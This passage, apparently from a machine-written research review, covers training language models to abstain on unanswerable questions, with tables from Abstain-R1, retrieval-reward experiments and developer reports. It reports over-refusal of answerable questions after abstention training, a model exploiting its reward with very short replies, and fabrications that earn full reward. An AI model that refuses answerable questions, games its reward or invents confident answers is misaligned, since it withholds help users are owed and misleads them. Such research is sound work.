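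They started from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, used SFT to teach the format, and then applied GRPO to mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. For an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if a second model judged the explanation correct. For an answerable one, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. (Every reply could also earn a point for its format.)

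The penalty for unnecessary abstention strongly affects when declining earns more reward than answering. Suppose the model can solve half of the answerable problems and would explain a missing condition correctly. If $u$ is the probability that a problem is unanswerable, answering earns $0.5(1-u)$ on average and declining earns $u-(1-u)$. Declining therefore earns more when $u$ is above 60%, compared with 33% without the penalty.

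| Version | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Answerable right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
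| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while false refusals rose by only 1.6 points. That small increase understates the method's downside, because the original model already declined almost a fifth of the answerable questions. The model in the last row, trained without unanswerable questions, is a better baseline. It almost never declined an answerable question and got 67.5% of them right. Compared with that model, the one trained to abstain had 10 points lower accuracy and a false refusal rate 20 points higher.

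The last row also supports the causal argument, since the same pipeline nearly eliminated abstention when it gave the model no reason to abstain. However, that version penalized abstention by deducting a point for every "I don't know". Most of the benefit didn't require reinforcement learning. Putting five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised refusals to 59.2% without any training, which suggests that the original model could already spot many faulty questions but rarely refused to answer them.

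### Checking answers against retrieved documents

Outside mathematics, there is often no answer key to base a reward on. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use web pages instead. A second language model compares each reply with retrieved passages, and the reply gets a reward of 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" therefore gets the same reward as a right answer.

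They compared several methods of training Qwen3 8B and 4B, which had already been through post-training. For SFT, they used the most factual of eight replies to each prompt, and for DPO, the two replies that differed most in factuality. The table gives the share of false claims in long texts and the share of wrong answers to short questions.

| Further training | 8B, long texts | 8B, short answers | 4B, long texts | 4B, short answers |
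|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| RL, judge of general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| RL, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| RL, binary retrieval-based reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to preference fine-tuning, because a judge that rates overall quality from 0 to 10 plays much the same role as a reward model. Training with this judge made long texts slightly less accurate in both models, though short answers became slightly more accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. Reinforcement learning with factual rewards made long texts much more accurate. DPO reduced false claims in long texts because Chen and colleagues had chosen the preferred replies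 for their accuracy.

Abstention emerged during training with the binary reward. The next table shows how Qwen3 8B responded to 100 questions of each kind when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if unsure. The counts of right answers and the original model's abstentions are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
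|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Original | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA | Binary reward | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | Original | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | Binary reward | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, training removed 44 wrong answers and about two right ones. On GPQA, it removed 22 wrong answers and between four and five right ones. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate on both tests as before, so training had not erased the facts.

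The model kept answering even though declining was always safe, because training penalized it for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum of the objective, two replies with equal rewards keep the odds they had at the start. If the model originally gave the right answer 90% of the time and declined 1% of the time, then after training it is still much more likely to answer correctly than to decline. If it was never right, it almost always declines. The model can thus become selective because of its starting probabilities, without a separate ability to judge what it has learned. When the penalty was too weak, the model exploited the reward by writing very short replies.

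The reward has a serious weakness with invented names. Web pages rarely contradict a story about a train crash that never happened, so a fluent fabrication could earn the full point. Chen and colleagues also discarded training prompts for which they found fewer than three relevant pages, which would exclude many questions about things that don't exist.

### What developers have done

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 to decline some questions during post-training. To improve factuality, Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write questions about them, and sampled several answers to each question. The model then scored these answers against the passage. When the answers were informative but consistently wrong, Llama 3 generated a refusal, which was used as training data. This resembles the relabelled SFT data that taught other models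 to decline unfamiliar questions, but the labels depend on what Llama 3 itself gets wrong.

Every question in that stage has an answer in the training text, so none of them is incoherent or uses an invented name. Llama's refusals seem to reflect this, since a habit of declining questions about obscure facts doesn't necessarily extend to faulty questions. Llama 3.2 3B declined most of a sample of PopQA questions in Kazei's experiments, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined only 33.8% of the unanswerable questions in Liang and colleagues' test, compared with 47.2% for the similarly sized Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

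A more recent open project, *K2-Horizon* (2026), added training questions that lack necessary details. Some ask for a product's calories or a current statistic without identifying the source or date, and their target answer is "[IDK]". The developers generated the training replies with the abstention prompt from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall that accounts for invented answers.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, according to a company article accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 22% and 24%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, reports that two versions of GPT-5 answered 46% and 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and hallucinated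 on 49% and 52%, which leaves only about 5% for abstentions.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6. A month later, it described "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also hallucinated slightly more than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and gave more right and more wrong answers.

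The tendency to decline thus doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next, and a model that knows more isn't necessarily more likely to decline when it should. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Anthropic's releases, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for declining instead of answering wrongly. These results come from finished models, so they can't show which training stage was responsible.

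### Does the habit generalise?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer, so refusing had a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of being right was below 10%. This small incentive raised Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable mathematics problems from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%, depending on the version.

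They then trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

This is surprising, because half of the training prompts had no instruction either. The reward may have given no credit for refusals on those prompts, which would have taught the model to refuse only on request, but this is unclear from the description of the experiment. Not all models depend so completely on an instruction, since many in AbstentionBench declined without a special prompt. Still, the result casts doubt on other abstention rates measured with an explicit instruction, including Chen and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, which is easy but works only if the model follows it.

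Another difficulty is that the gains can be smaller on new kinds of question. Abstain-R1 improved by 59 points on a test drawn largely from the same sources as its training data. On two benchmarks outside its training data, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. The high starting rate limited the second gain, but the first could have been much larger.

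*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time and tested them on other subjects. The abstention learned through SFT transferred partially, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. However, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single unanswerable mathematics problem can affect when a reasoning model abstains. This would be consistent with the effect of one unanswerable example in Abstain-R1's prompt, and suggests that such training partly activates an ability the model already has.

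These reinforcement learning experiments report no results for under-trained tokens, invented terms or incoherent professional questions. The closest inputs they cover are problems with missing information and questions with false premises. The evidence on invented terms comes from Becker and colleagues' rewritten SFT examples.
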